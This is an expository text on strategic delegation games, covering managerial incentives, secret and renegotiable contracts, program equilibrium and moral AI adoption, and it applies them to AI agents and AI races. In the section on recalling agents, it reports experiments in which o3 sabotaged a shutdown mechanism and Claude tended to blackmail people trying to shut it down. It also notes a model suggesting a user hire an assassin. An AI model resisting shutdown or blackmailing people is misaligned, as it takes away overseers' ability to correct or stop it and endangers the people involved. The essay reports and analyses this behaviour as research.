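With more than two equal contestants, each supplies less than half of the total effort. The others will therefore reduce their effort somewhat if one of them commits to more, so aggressive agents become worthwhile again. Kräkel and Sliwka (2002), in *Strategic Delegation and Mergers in Oligopolistic Contests*, studied firms that fight over a market of fixed size and whose owners reward managers for a mixture of profit and sales, as in Fershtman and Judd's model. With only two firms, both owners reward profit alone in the paper's main equilibrium.

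If three firms compete for sales worth 100 and all their managers maximise profit, each firm spends 22.2 and earns 11.1. If one owner then puts a third of the weight on sales, her manager spends 37.5, the other two managers cut back to 18.75 each, and her profit rises to 12.5. But the other owners can also put weight on sales. In equilibrium, all three put a sixth of the weight on sales, and each firm spends 26.7 and earns 6.7.

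Kräkel and Sliwka also found more extreme outcomes, possible even with two firms, in which one manager cares only about sales and every other firm gives up. This works only if the other managers are already fairly timid, because the aggressor would have to spend as much as the whole market is worth to keep out a manager who simply maximises profit. If two owners appoint managers who care only about sales, neither manager has a reason to stop spending.

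### Research that leaks

When firms compete in research, a rival may learn from what they discover, which economists call a spillover. Kopel and Riegler (2008), in *Delegation in an R&D Game with Spillovers*, studied firms that first invest in research to lower their costs and then choose how much to produce. Owners can delegate both decisions to a manager.

Without spillovers, both owners appoint aggressive managers. The firms do more research and produce more, but earn less than they would if the owners ran them. With spillovers, a firm's research also lowers its rival's costs, so its owner has less reason to push for research. If production is cheap to begin with, owners then sometimes discourage their managers from being aggressive, and the firms do less research, produce less and earn more. Kopel and Riegler found that society as a whole benefits from the aggressive managers but is worse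 off when owners discourage aggression.

Results in this area are easy to get wrong. Zhang and Zhang (1997), in *R&D in a strategic delegation game*, also found that owners reward sales when spillovers are small and penalise them when spillovers are large, but concluded that firms with managers always earn less. *R&D in a strategic delegation game revisited* found errors in their derivations and gave counterexamples to their main propositions.

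*R&D spillovers and strategic delegation in oligopolistic contests* (2004) studied a contest with spillovers. Without spillovers, a firm with a manager has a strong strategic advantage over one whose owner makes the decisions, and each owner does better by delegating unless managers are too expensive. With the largest possible spillovers, firms are very likely to behave as if they were colluding, and strategic delegation matters less.

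### What an advisor would need to know about an AI race

Suppose a company developing AI asks a loyal advisor whether to hand its research to an agent that would race harder than the company itself would. The advisor would need to know whether a rival would slow down or speed up on seeing such an agent. If the rival would speed up, a gentler agent may be better.

In the simple contest, whether a company benefits from an aggressive agent depends on the number of rivals and who is ahead. A company with one roughly equal competitor has almost nothing to gain strategically from appointing one. A clear leader might discourage the company behind it by appointing an aggressive agent, but if the trailing company does so, it will probably provoke the leader. When there are several similar companies, each has some reason to appoint an aggressive agent, but all of them are worse off if they all do.

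The advisor would also have to know where the rival thinks it stands, since the rival will act on its own estimate. If two companies each believe they are ahead, each will speed up when it sees the other speed up. A company also gains less from making discoveries faster if they quickly leak to its competitors.

These models also leave out harms that a real race might cause. In the simple contest, extra effort burdens only the side that makes it. If rushed work could cause an accident that harmed everyone, a principal would have to count her own share of that harm, even if her rival caused the accident by speeding up in response to her agent.

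An advisor who has no idea how the rival will respond has no strategic reason to recommend a more aggressive agent or a gentler one. Any large departure from the principal's aims still directly hurts the principal, so the advisor should recommend an agent who shares those aims.

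## What happens when every side follows the advice

An advisor who is confident that the rival would back down should recommend an aggressive agent, but the rival's advisor may be reasoning the same way. When two firms choose quantities, both owners end up offering their managers a bonus of 12 per unit, and each earns 288 instead of the 400 they would earn without bonuses. Reaching this outcome may take more than one step, since an advisor may consider only the rival's current manager.

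### Round by round

In the earlier market, the price is 60 minus total output and production costs nothing. An owner's best bonus is 15 minus a quarter of her rival's. Suppose neither owner offers a bonus at first, and they then take turns choosing the best contract given the other's current one.

| Change | Owner 1 earns | Owner 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| No bonuses | 400 | 400 |
| Owner 1 offers 15 | 450 | 225 |
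| Owner 2 offers 11.25 | 295.3 | 253.1 |
| Owner 1 cuts hers to 12.19 | 297.1 | 285.6 |
| Owner 2 raises hers to 11.95 | 288.6 | 285.8 |

Every change benefits the owner who makes it, at least until the other responds. Owner 1 gains 50 from her first bonus, then loses about 155 when owner 2 answers it. Later changes matter little. Owner 1's second change gains her less than 2, and further changes bring both bonuses closer to 12.

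If the owners instead change their contracts at the same time, both offer a bonus of 15 in the first round and earn only 250 each. Their advisors then tell them to cut the bonus to 11.25, then to raise it to 12.19. Each round reduces the gap between the bonuses and 12 to a quarter of its previous size.

The escalation stops because an owner wants a less aggressive manager when her rival's manager becomes more aggressive. When the rival firm cuts back, the price of everything her own firm sells rises. But if the rival's manager is already aggressive, her firm sells less and so gains less from the higher price. She never wants to offer a bonus of more than 15, whatever the rival offers.

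### What would remove the limit

This limit depends on owners who care about their own profit. Suppose each owner cares only about how far her profit exceeds the other's. With bonuses $k_1$ and $k_2$, firm 1's lead is

$$\frac{(60 - k_1 - k_2)(k_1 - k_2)}{3}$$

which is highest when $k_1$ is 30, whatever the other owner does. If both owners offer 30, the firms make 60 units between them, the price falls to zero and neither firm earns anything. A loyal advisor would still have to recommend the bonus of 30, because it serves what these owners want.

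The limit also depends on each owner having only one manager. In *On the competitive effects of divisionalization*, Corchón and González-Maestre (2000) let firms set up independent divisions that compete with each other as well as with the rival. This sounds self-defeating, but extra divisions commit a firm to producing more, and the rival then produces less. In the market above, a firm with $m$ divisions whose rival has $t$ earns

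$$\frac{3600\,m}{(m+t+1)^2}$$

which is highest when $m = t + 1$. Each firm always wants one more division than its rival has.

With one division each, the firms earn 400 each. If firm 1 sets up a second, it earns 450 and its rival earns 225. If the rival does the same, both earn 288. These profits match those from the bonuses, but with divisions the escalation continues. A third division raises a firm's profit from 288 to 300, and the rival's best response is to have four. Once each firm has ten, each earns 82.

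Corchón and González-Maestre proved that if divisions cost nothing and there are enough firms, the firms never settle on a finite number of divisions. The market then reaches perfect competition, and profits disappear. The number of firms needed depends on the shape of demand, and two are enough if demand is a straight line, as it is here. Corchón and González-Maestre suggested that the result might explain why fast-food companies have so many outlets, but that it might also mean the model is too extreme.

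If each division costs money to set up, firms again stop at a limited number. At a cost of 30 each, neither firm would go beyond two, since a third would add only 12. Baye, Crocker and Ju (1996), in *Divisionalization, Franchising, and Divestiture Incentives in Oligopoly*, found that firms still create divisions when doing so is costly. The firms' profits fall, but society gains overall. Gonzalez-Maestre (2000), in *Divisionalization and delegation in oligopoly*, added managers with strategic contracts to each division. He found that the market approaches perfect competition as the cost of a division falls towards zero, even with only a few firms.

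This limit could be weak where firms compete through AI agents, because copies of an agent may cost very little. But the copies would have to actually compete with one another, and identical copies might easily avoid doing so.

### More than two firms

*Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* gives formulas for any number of firms that choose their outputs at the same time. In the market above, if $n$ owners all choose their best contracts, each offers a bonus of $60(n-1)/(n^2+1)$ and earns

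$$\frac{3600\,n}{(n^2+1)^2}$$

If all the managers simply maximised profit, each firm would earn $3600/(n+1)^2$.

| Firms | Bonus | Profit per firm without bonuses | Profit per firm with bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 400 | 288 |
| 3 | 12 | 225 | 108 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 100 | 26.6 |

When every firm uses a bonus to make its manager more aggressive, profits fall by 28 percent with two firms, 52 percent with three and 73 percent with five. The managers do not become more aggressive as firms are added, and the bonus is smaller with five firms than with two or three. But $n$ firms with bonuses produce as much in total as $n^2$ firms without them, so five firms produce as much as 25.

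An owner still earns less by being the only one not to offer a bonus. If there are three firms and the other two offer bonuses of 12, an owner who offers none earns 81 instead of the 108 it would earn by also offering 12.

Buyers gain from the bonuses. Economists measure this gain by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they actually pay. With two firms, the bonuses raise consumer surplus by 352, from 800 to 1,152, while the owners together lose 224. With five firms, buyers gain 414 and the owners lose 367. A public authority would therefore have reason to welcome the advice even though the owners lose by it, at least in an ordinary market. If principals fight over something that no third party buys, their losses may not benefit anyone.

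### When handing over costs control

In an invented example, both owners also count the loss of control. An owner who hands control to an agent loses $h$, the value she places on that control. Her rival loses $e$, the harm that the agent does to the rival's firm outside the market, for example by damaging a computer network that both firms use.

| | Owner 2 keeps control | Owner 2 hands over |
|---|---|---|
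| Owner 1 keeps control | 400, 400 | 256 − e, 448 − h |
| Owner 1 hands over | 448 − h, 256 − e | 288 − h − e, 288 − h − e |

Owner 1 therefore gains $48 - h$ by handing over if owner 2 keeps control, and $32 - h$ if owner 2 hands over too. Her choice does not affect the harm $e$ from her rival's agent, so $e$ drops out of the comparison. Her own agent harms her rival, but an advisor loyal only to her does not count that harm.

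If $h$ is below 32, both advisors recommend handing over control, and each owner ends up worse off by $112 + h + e$ than if neither had done so. For example, if $h$ is 20 and $e$ is 30, each owner gets 238 instead of 400. If $e$ is 300, each owner gets −32, but both advisors still recommend handing over control, because an owner who kept it while her rival handed over would get −44.

When $h$ is between 32 and 48, each owner wants to hand over control only if the other does not. If $h$ is 40, an owner who is known to have handed over first gets 408, and the other does best to keep control and accept $256 - e$. So each advisor has a reason to recommend handing over quickly. If both owners hand over before learning what the other has done, each gets $248 - e$.

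If the law made each owner pay for the harm her agent causes, her advisor would take $e$ into account. Handing over would then be worthwhile only if $h + e$ were below 48, or below 32 if the rival had also handed over. With $h$ at 20 and $e$ at 30, neither owner would hand over. The owners could also make an enforceable agreement to keep control, or use agents that commit to cooperate. Loyal advisors should recommend either option if it is possible.

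### Selection without an advisor

Aggressive agents can spread even if nobody recommends them. Suppose many firms meet in random pairs, each pair competes in a market like the one above, and firms copy whichever contract earns more. When almost no firms offer a bonus, a firm with a bonus of 12 earns about 448 and the others earn about 400. When half of the firms offer it, those firms earn 368 on average and the rest earn 328. When all of them offer it, each earns 288. Firms with the bonus always earn more than firms without it, so the bonus keeps spreading while average profits fall.

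Economists have applied the same reasoning to people's preferences. In these models, people act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* calls this an indirect approach, because selection acts on preferences rather than directly on behaviour. A preference is evolutionarily stable if a few people with a different preference cannot do better and spread.

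Helmut Bester and Werner Güth found in 1998 that altruistic preferences are stable in a simple model where each person's effort benefits the other. Possajennikov (2000) extended the model to interactions where one person's action harms the other and found that spite can be stable there (*On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences*). This matches the advice in Potters and Yang's model, where an owner should choose a gentle agent if the rival's action helps her and an aggressive one if it hurts her.

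Selection and advice lead to the same preferences because both stop changing them when nobody can earn more by changing theirs alone. Both stop there even if everyone could earn more by changing together.

In a longer discussion paper, *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, Possajennikov found that spite is stable for a large set of parameters. He also found that only selfish preferences are stable if people cannot see each other's preferences, since hidden spite does not make a rival back down.

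### Managers who bargain

In the cases so far, owners have written the contracts and managers have accepted them. When managers can bargain, they push for larger bonuses than their owners want, which can make delegation unattractive. Fanti and colleagues measured a manager's bargaining power on a scale from 0, where the owner decides alone, to 1, where the manager decides alone.

Suppose their model applies to the market above, only one owner delegates, and her manager has bargaining power $\beta$. The owner and manager agree on a bonus of $15 + 45\beta$, and the owner earns $450(1 - \beta^2)$. If $\beta$ is one third, the bonus is 30 and the owner earns 400, the same as without delegating.

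For identical products, both owners delegate if their managers' power is below one third, and the dilemma remains. Above one third, each owner earns more by making the same choice as the other. For example, if the managers' power is one half, an owner earns 400 when neither delegates and 338 when she alone delegates. If her rival delegates, she earns 128 by delegating too and 56 by not delegating.

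An owner's promise not to delegate is more believable here because she would lose by breaking it if her rival kept his, whereas in the original dilemma she would gain. Two advisors who could talk to each other might therefore not need an enforceable agreement to keep both owners from delegating.

Strong managers can end delegation if the products differ enough. Suppose an extra unit from one firm lowers the other's price by only half as much as before, and the managers' power is still one half. If her rival abstains, an owner earns 576 by abstaining and 434 by delegating. If her rival delegates, she earns 414 by abstaining and 327 by delegating. Abstaining is more profitable in both cases, so neither owner delegates, and both earn more than they would if both delegated.

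But when Fanti and colleagues let owners choose how much bargaining power their managers would have, delegation returned for a wide range of products. Owners who competed on quantity even chose managers with some. This way out of the dilemma also seems less likely with AI agents, because an owner who writes her agent's objective does not have to negotiate with it.

The outcome also depends on the kind of contract. Berr (2011), in *Stackelberg equilibria in managerial delegation games*, modeled owners who first choose what to reward besides profit and then how much weight to give it. He found that a "multiplicative" incentive is each owner's best choice whatever the other does, and that it resolves the dilemma without changing the order of moves.

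### Who commits first

All these results assume that the two owners choose their contracts at the same time, and that their managers then choose outputs at the same time. Kim and Kwon (2017), in *Strategic delegation and second mover advantage in duopoly*, studied what happens if one firm goes first. The table applies their formulas to the market above, along with one result from *Strategic delegation effects on Cournot and Stackelberg competition* (Michelacakis, 2016) for contracts signed one after the other.

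| Order of decisions | First firm earns | Second firm earns |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts together, then outputs together | 288 | 288 |
| Contracts together, then outputs in turn | 200 | 300 |
| Contracts in turn, then outputs together | 300 | 200 |
| Contracts in turn, then outputs in turn | 225 | 169 |
| First firm's contract and output, then the second firm's | 450 | 225 |

Suppose the owners sign contracts at the same time, and manager 1 then chooses his output before manager 2. Owner 1 offers no bonus, because her manager can already influence his rival by moving first. Owner 2 offers 20. Manager 1 knows that his rival will produce a lot in any case, so he makes only 20 units, and manager 2 makes 30. Without owner 2's bonus, manager 1 would have made 30 and manager 2 only 15.

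Kim and Kwon offered a possible example from the Korean music industry, where the newest of three large record companies often uses contracts based on sales. They admitted that the company's success might have other causes.

In the last row of the table, neither owner wants an aggressive manager. Firm 1 has already fixed its output by the time owner 2 writes her contract, so an aggressive manager at firm 2 can't influence it. Owner 1 doesn't need an aggressive manager because one who maximises profit will already use the advantage of moving first.

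When more firms choose outputs in turn, only the late ones gain, and only compared with a market that has the same order of moves but no managers. In *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*, every manager except the first gets a bonus, and later managers get larger ones. With three firms in the market above, the bonuses from first to last are 0, 6.7 and 20.

When all three firms have aggressive managers, they earn 44, 67 and 78. Without managers, they would earn 225, 113 and 56, so only the last firm is better off. If they chose their outputs at the same time rather than in turn, each would earn 108 even with aggressive managers.

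An owner does best to sign her manager's contract first, even though she may want him to choose his output second. If the managers will choose their outputs at the same time, she earns 300 by signing first, 288 by signing at the same time as her rival and 200 by signing second. Michelacakis proved that an owner who signs first earns the same profit as one who signs at the same time as her rival but whose manager chooses output second, and that this also holds in some markets where the demand curve is not a straight line.

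Something similar can happen in a contest between equals, where committing to a level of spending brings no gain. The economist Gürtler studied firms whose employees lobby for a government contract, when the employees' pay can depend only on which firm wins. He found that each firm would rather set its employee's pay before the other does.

Kim and Kwon found the reverse when firms compete on price. If the owners sign contracts at the same time, the firm that sets its price first has the advantage. If they sign in turn, the second firm does. So an advisor who knows that the rival can see the agent still needs to know whether the firms compete on price or quantity before saying whether to hurry.

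## Why the agent must be visible and hard to recall

In the examples so far, the rival knew exactly which agent it faced and was sure that the agent would stay in charge. But contracts between owners and managers are often private, and the parties can usually rewrite them. Economists found in the 1990s that either fact can eliminate the strategic gain in a simple model, though later work recovered part of the gain.

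### Secret contracts

If manager 1's contract is secret in the market where the price is 60 minus total output, manager 2 has to guess what it contains, and owner 1 cannot change his guess by changing the contract. If he expects no bonus, adding one only makes her manager produce too much. If he expects a bonus and cuts his output, she still does best to leave it out. Manager 2 can follow this reasoning, so he expects no bonus, and each firm makes 20 units, as it would without delegation.

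Katz (1991) concludes in *Game-Playing Agents* that, for games in general, secret contracts make no difference to the Nash equilibrium outcomes, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice, if two conditions hold. Everyone must know that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between principal and agent, such as getting the agent to work hard. The principal and agent must also have the same preferences over income and effort.

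Katz thought these conditions typically fail. For example, an owner who can't watch her salesman may have to pay him a commission to make him work. Even without reading the contract, a rival who knows the trade will expect the salesman to chase sales. The commission then commits him to competing hard, even though she chose it for another reason.

The two owners in this market each earn 400 with secret bonuses and 288 with visible ones, so a rule that made firms publish their executives' pay could lower their profits. In Potters and Yang's price-setting market, by contrast, owners gain from gentle managers only if the contracts are visible. They each earn 67.2 with visible contracts and 44.4 with secret ones.

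### When the rival sees only that there is an agent

A rival may know that it is dealing with an agent without knowing his instructions. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, argued that this can be enough for delegation to work. In their example, a proposer makes either a low offer, which gives him $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which gives him $1 and her $5. If she refuses, both get nothing. She would rather have $1 than nothing, so he makes the low offer.

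Suppose she can now hire an agent on one of two contracts. A tough contract pays the agent only if he refuses a low offer or accepts a high one. A weak contract pays him only if he accepts, whatever the offer. If the proposer could read the contract, she would choose the tough one and he would make the high offer. If he can see only that she has hired someone, he has to guess which contract she chose. The low offer is at least as good for him as the high one if he thinks the chance of a weak contract is at least one in five. If she expects him to think so, she won't hire anyone.

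Koçkesen and Ok found it unreasonable for the proposer to guess that the agent will accept low offers. Agents cost money, and a responder who wanted to accept low offers could do so herself for free. The proposer should therefore conclude that she hired the agent to reject them. Koçkesen and Ok proved a version of this for a wide class of games in which the players move in turn and only one of them can delegate, as long as the agent is cheap enough and nobody renegotiates his contract.

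The argument relies on the agent having no other use. In the model, the agent only makes decisions, which take no effort and which the principal could make just as well. People have many ordinary reasons to use AI agents, including speed and low cost, so a rival who meets one learns little about how aggressive it is.

### Looking is imperfect and costs something

Even a rival who looks may see the wrong thing. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that a very small chance of such an error can remove the whole advantage of committing first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with a game much like Bagwell's. The table shows its payoffs, with the leader's first.

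| | Follower cuts back | Follower does not cut back |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a lot | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader produces the usual amount | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

A follower who can see the leader's choice cuts back only if the leader produces a lot. The leader therefore produces a lot and gets 4.80 instead of 3.20.

Now suppose the follower's information is wrong one time in a hundred. If she is certain that the leader will produce a lot, she will treat any report to the contrary as an error and cut back anyway. But a leader who knows this will produce the usual amount and get 6.40, so the follower can't be certain that the leader will produce a lot. The only equilibrium without randomness is the one in which the leader produces the usual amount and the follower does not cut back.

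Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on assuming that players don't randomize. There is also an equilibrium in which the leader produces a lot 99 percent of the time, and the follower cuts back about half the time even when she receives a report that the leader produced little. The leader expects about 4.78, almost as much as with perfect information, and still expects 4.60 with a 10 percent error rate.

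Huck and Müller's results fit this view better. At each level of noise, 20 leaders played five rounds, each round against a different follower. With 1 percent noise, the number of leaders who produced a lot rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10 percent noise, it rose from 7 to 14. So noise discouraged commitment at first, but less once people had some practice. The players also knew the exact error rate, which real competitors rarely do.

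A similar problem arises when it is costly to observe the leader. A follower who is sure what the leader has done has no reason to pay to check, and a leader has no reason to commit if nobody checks. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that even a small cost of observing the leader removes the value of commitment in many standard games. Commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational. A principal who wants her agent to influence a rival should therefore make the agent as easy to observe as possible.

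### Contracts that can be rewritten

Suppose owner 1 publishes a contract with a bonus of 12, and manager 2 believes it and cuts back to 16 units. Before manager 1 chooses his output, owner 1 can offer him a new contract that rewards only profit. Their firm then earns 36 more, which the two can share. If manager 2 expects this, he ignores the published contract and makes 20 units.

Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain why the problem is general when players move in turn. A contract influences the rival by making the agent respond to some moves in a way that leaves the agent and principal jointly worse off. If the rival makes such a move, the agent and principal gain by changing the contract. The rival knows this, so a contract that they can easily change has no strategic effect.

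The effect can return if something hinders a new agreement. In one example, a responder gets 1 by accepting a low offer, 3 by accepting a high one and nothing by refusing a low one. She signs a contract to pay an outsider a fee that is 1 lower if she refuses. Refusing a low offer now leaves her no worse off than accepting it, because the lower fee offsets the 1 she gives up, so she can credibly threaten to refuse.

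If a low offer comes anyway, she and the outsider could share a gain of 1 by agreeing that she should accept it. She would ask him to take a smaller fee if she accepts. But he cannot see the offer, and he suspects that it was high and that she only wants to pay him less. He refuses to change the contract, so her threat to reject low offers remains credible. Gerratana and Koçkesen also give an example of a game in which this kind of ignorance does not help.

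Mathias Dewatripont described a similar effect in earlier work. An established firm signs a contract with its union, and a newcomer sees the contract before deciding whether to enter the market. The firm and the union can renegotiate afterwards, but by then the firm has private information that affects its payoff. This makes a new deal harder to reach, so the original contract may keep the newcomer out.

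In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) studied public contracts that principals and agents can secretly renegotiate before the agents compete. The agents here also have private information. A public contract can still influence the rival, depending on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements and whether each side's action helps or harms the other. In their model, the possibility of renegotiation is crucial for these effects. So publishing a contract is not necessarily pointless just because the owner could rewrite it.

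### What a rival can verify about an AI agent

A rival dealing with an AI agent would want to know which model is running, what its owner has told it to do, and whether the owner can step in. The rival can learn something about the model, but very little about the owner's instructions or ability to intervene.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) cites the Agent2Agent Protocol, an emerging standard for communication between AI agents that requires each agent to provide an "Agent Card" with details such as its identity, provider, version, capabilities and security requirements. The card does not certify any limits on the agent's behaviour. The paper also cites studies that found recognisable styles in the outputs of different AI systems, from which a rival might guess the model, though not reliably.

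Even if the rival knows the model, it may not know the agent's instructions. Hadfield and Koh note that developers generally hide the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany a user's request, and that filters can change the output further. Even reading all of this might not let the rival predict what the agent will do. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. A rival could learn something from how the agent has behaved in similar situations, but that record loses its value if the owner can quickly change the instructions.

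An agent may have some rules that its owner cannot remove. Ao and Wu cite the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec that neither developers nor users can override, and the "hard constraints" in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The company that makes the model can still remove such rules, and the owner can switch to another model. Because these rules mostly forbid harmful conduct, they are better suited to backing up a promise of restraint than a threat.

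Technology may also make contracts harder to rewrite. *Mediated Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2025) designs contracts that deter renegotiation by giving the parties additional private information. These can run as smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically on a public blockchain, without a trusted third party. But a smart contract that fixes the terms of a deal does not stop an owner from shutting down her AI agent.

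### How much control a principal can keep

In Schelling's game, the rival gets 3 by holding back. If it presses, it gets 2 if the agent stands firm and 5 if the principal steps in and gives way. If she steps in with probability $q$, pressing is worth

$$2(1-q) + 5q = 2 + 3q$$

to the rival. This is less than 3 as long as $q$ is below one third. So the principal can keep some control and still get the full benefit of the rival's retreat.

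Something must stop the owner from stepping in whenever she likes, because a rival that knows she can always overrule her agent will press her every time. An owner who constantly watches her AI agent and can correct it at any time still benefits directly from its speed and skill, but she gets almost no strategic gain.

If an owner can change her agent's instructions only after a delay, she gains some commitment and keeps some ability to correct the agent. For example, if an AI agent sets prices every minute and she can change its instructions only overnight, she is committed for a day. A longer delay strengthens the commitment but also gives a faulty agent more time to do damage.

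The principal might want to keep an off switch for use only if the agent malfunctions. The rival would then suspect that she would claim a malfunction whenever the agent's refusal to back down hurt her. Giving the switch to an outsider with no stake in the contest might help, if the rival trusts the outsider.

An agent that resists being switched off is also hard to recall. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Claude tended to blackmail people who appeared to be trying to shut it down. This resistance is a poor substitute for a deliberate commitment, because the owner did not choose it and cannot be sure that the agent will use its independence to do what she wanted.

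### Agents that cooperate with agents like themselves

Visible commitments can also help principals who want to compete less. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) argues that good outcomes require agents that both do what their principals want and work well together. It does not focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agent. When they do respond, the two requirements can conflict, because a principal who can recall her agent can also break the agent's promise to cooperate.

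The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs.

| | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| One side cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| One side defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. If an agent always cooperated, the other side would defect and get 5, so a principal needs a conditional agent, who cooperates only with the right kind of counterpart.

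Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed in *Observable Contracts* that if everyone knows the contracts, delegation can make any Pareto optimal outcome, including mutual cooperation, the only subgame perfect equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.

In the bonus market, each owner could sign a contract that offers no bonus if the other owner has signed the same contract, and a bonus of 12 otherwise. If both sign it, each earns 400. If one owner instead offers a bonus of 12 regardless, the other's contract also offers 12 and the owner who switched earns 288, so neither has a reason to switch.

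Contracts of this kind are puzzling because each refers to the other. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* describes a widespread intuition, the idea of cooperating with anyone who uses the same strategy, and raises the question of whether it is correct. If my strategy depends on yours and yours depends on mine, it isn't obvious that either is well defined.

A computer program can be a visible agent because another program can read its text. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz let players submit programs that inspect each other before acting. A matching program, for example, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

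| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Matching program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Always defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Matching program | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

When both sides use the matching program, each gets 3 and neither can do better by switching. Against any of these three programs, the matching program does at least as well as always defecting. A principal can therefore use it without waiting for the other side to do the same, as long as committing to a program doesn't itself reduce her payoff.

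The programs cooperate only if their texts are identical, so if one programmer adds a blank line, both programs defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) studied a more robust approach, in which programs simulate each other instead of comparing text. But each program would then have to simulate the other simulating it, without end.

A little randomness can stop this. Suppose a program cooperates outright 10 percent of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every program in the chain copies it. A program that always defects would average 1.4 against this one, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. The copying program is not perfectly protected, because it gets only 0.9 against a defector.

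Similar arrangements are possible between people. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, study contracts that commit the parties to a cooperative action if the contracts all agree and are void otherwise. Szentes (2009), in *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems*, lets principals write contracts that depend on one another's. He found that these contracts are generally incomplete, so they may limit what a principal can do without specifying a single action.

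Principals who can make such deals may cooperate at someone else's expense. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* considers owners who can see and renegotiate their contracts before their managers compete on quantity. These owners can reach any market outcome that gives each of them at least as much as ordinary delegation would. In the bonus market, they could split a monopolist's profit, earning 450 each, and buyers would pay 30 instead of the 12 they would pay if both owners offered bonuses.

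### When to recommend a conditional agent

Before recommending a conditional agent, a loyal advisor would need to know that the other side will run the program it has shown and cannot replace it at the last moment. The principal has to offer the same assurance about her own agent, since the other side's agent will cooperate only if it can recognise hers. The advisor should also check what her agent will do if the other side doesn't match. In the bonus market, an agent who then competed without a bonus would leave her with 256 instead of 288. If the principals are competing firms, the advisor should warn them that a competition authority may treat the arrangement as a cartel.

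Mistakes are tolerable if they are rare enough. Compared with always defecting, a matching agent in the prisoner's dilemma above gains its principal 2 each time it recognises a true match and loses her 1 each time it mistakes a defector for a match. If committing to the agent has no other downside, the advisor should recommend the agent as long as it is less than twice as likely to be fooled as to find a true match. If the commitment means giving up valuable control, the gain must outweigh that loss too.

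*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* explores what agents could achieve if they were extremely transparent to one another and could make credible commitments. It describes these abilities as beyond current systems. Today's AI agents can follow an instruction to cooperate with their own kind, but the other side can't verify that they will.

### An AI that cannot defect

Ao and Wu studied a simpler commitment, using an AI agent that always cooperates. They call it a "moral AI", but the name refers only to this restriction and doesn't imply that the agent wants anything. The alternative is an unconstrained AI, which can cooperate or defect as its user wishes.

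Their users play the prisoner's dilemma with strangers. Some users are selfish and care only about the payoffs in the table. The others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra 3 from mutual cooperation and so value it at 6. Users can see which AI a stranger has chosen, but not which type the stranger is.

Without AI, a conditional cooperator who thinks the other side will cooperate with probability $p$ expects a payoff of $6p$ from cooperating and $5p + (1-p)$ from defecting. She cooperates only if $p$ is at least one half. If fewer than half of the population are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and gets a payoff of 1, including the conditional cooperators who would have cooperated with each other.

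Moral AI changes this, because a conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI is happy to cooperate with someone who is bound to cooperate. Let $x$ be the share of conditional cooperators, and assume nobody else uses moral AI. A conditional cooperator who adopts it gets 6 instead of 1 when she meets another conditional cooperator, a gain of 5, and loses 1 when she meets a selfish person. She gains on average if $5x > 1-x$, that is, if $x$ is more than one sixth. Selfish people never adopt moral AI, because they would rather exploit those who do.

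If a third of the population are conditional cooperators, 60 percent of them use moral AI in equilibrium. The table shows what each group earns, leaving out the extra satisfaction from cooperating.

| | Share of population | Average material payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators with moral AI | 20% | 1.0 |
| Conditional cooperators with unconstrained AI | 13% | 1.4 |
| Selfish people | 67% | 1.8 |

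Every group earns at least the 1 it would get if everyone defected, but selfish people gain the most. The users of moral AI gain only satisfaction, which is worth another 1 to them on average, and an advisor loyal to one of them would have to count that satisfaction.

Ao and Wu then assume that preferences become more common over time when the people who hold them earn more. Since selfish people earn more, the share of conditional cooperators falls. The use of moral AI falls too, and stops when that share reaches one sixth. Everyone then defects again. Without moral AI, the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at a third, because both types would have earned the same.

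In general, if the payoffs are $T$ for defecting against a cooperator, $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $S$ for cooperating with a defector, and $b$ is the extra value that conditional cooperators put on mutual cooperation, the share at which adoption ends is

$$\frac{P-S}{R+b-S}$$

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition may favour unrestrained AI because it can behave well when that is useful and still take other profitable actions. In Ao and Wu's model, people choose the restrained AI because it is restrained. Demand for it disappears only because its use reduces the share of people who want it.

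Ao and Wu tested the result by changing three of their assumptions, including how often people can see a stranger's AI. When people see it only some of the time, moral AI brings less cooperation from others, so conditional cooperators give it up sooner. If people see it half the time, adoption ends when the share of conditional cooperators falls to one third instead of one sixth. Poorer visibility therefore reduces cooperation but protects more of the cooperative preferences.

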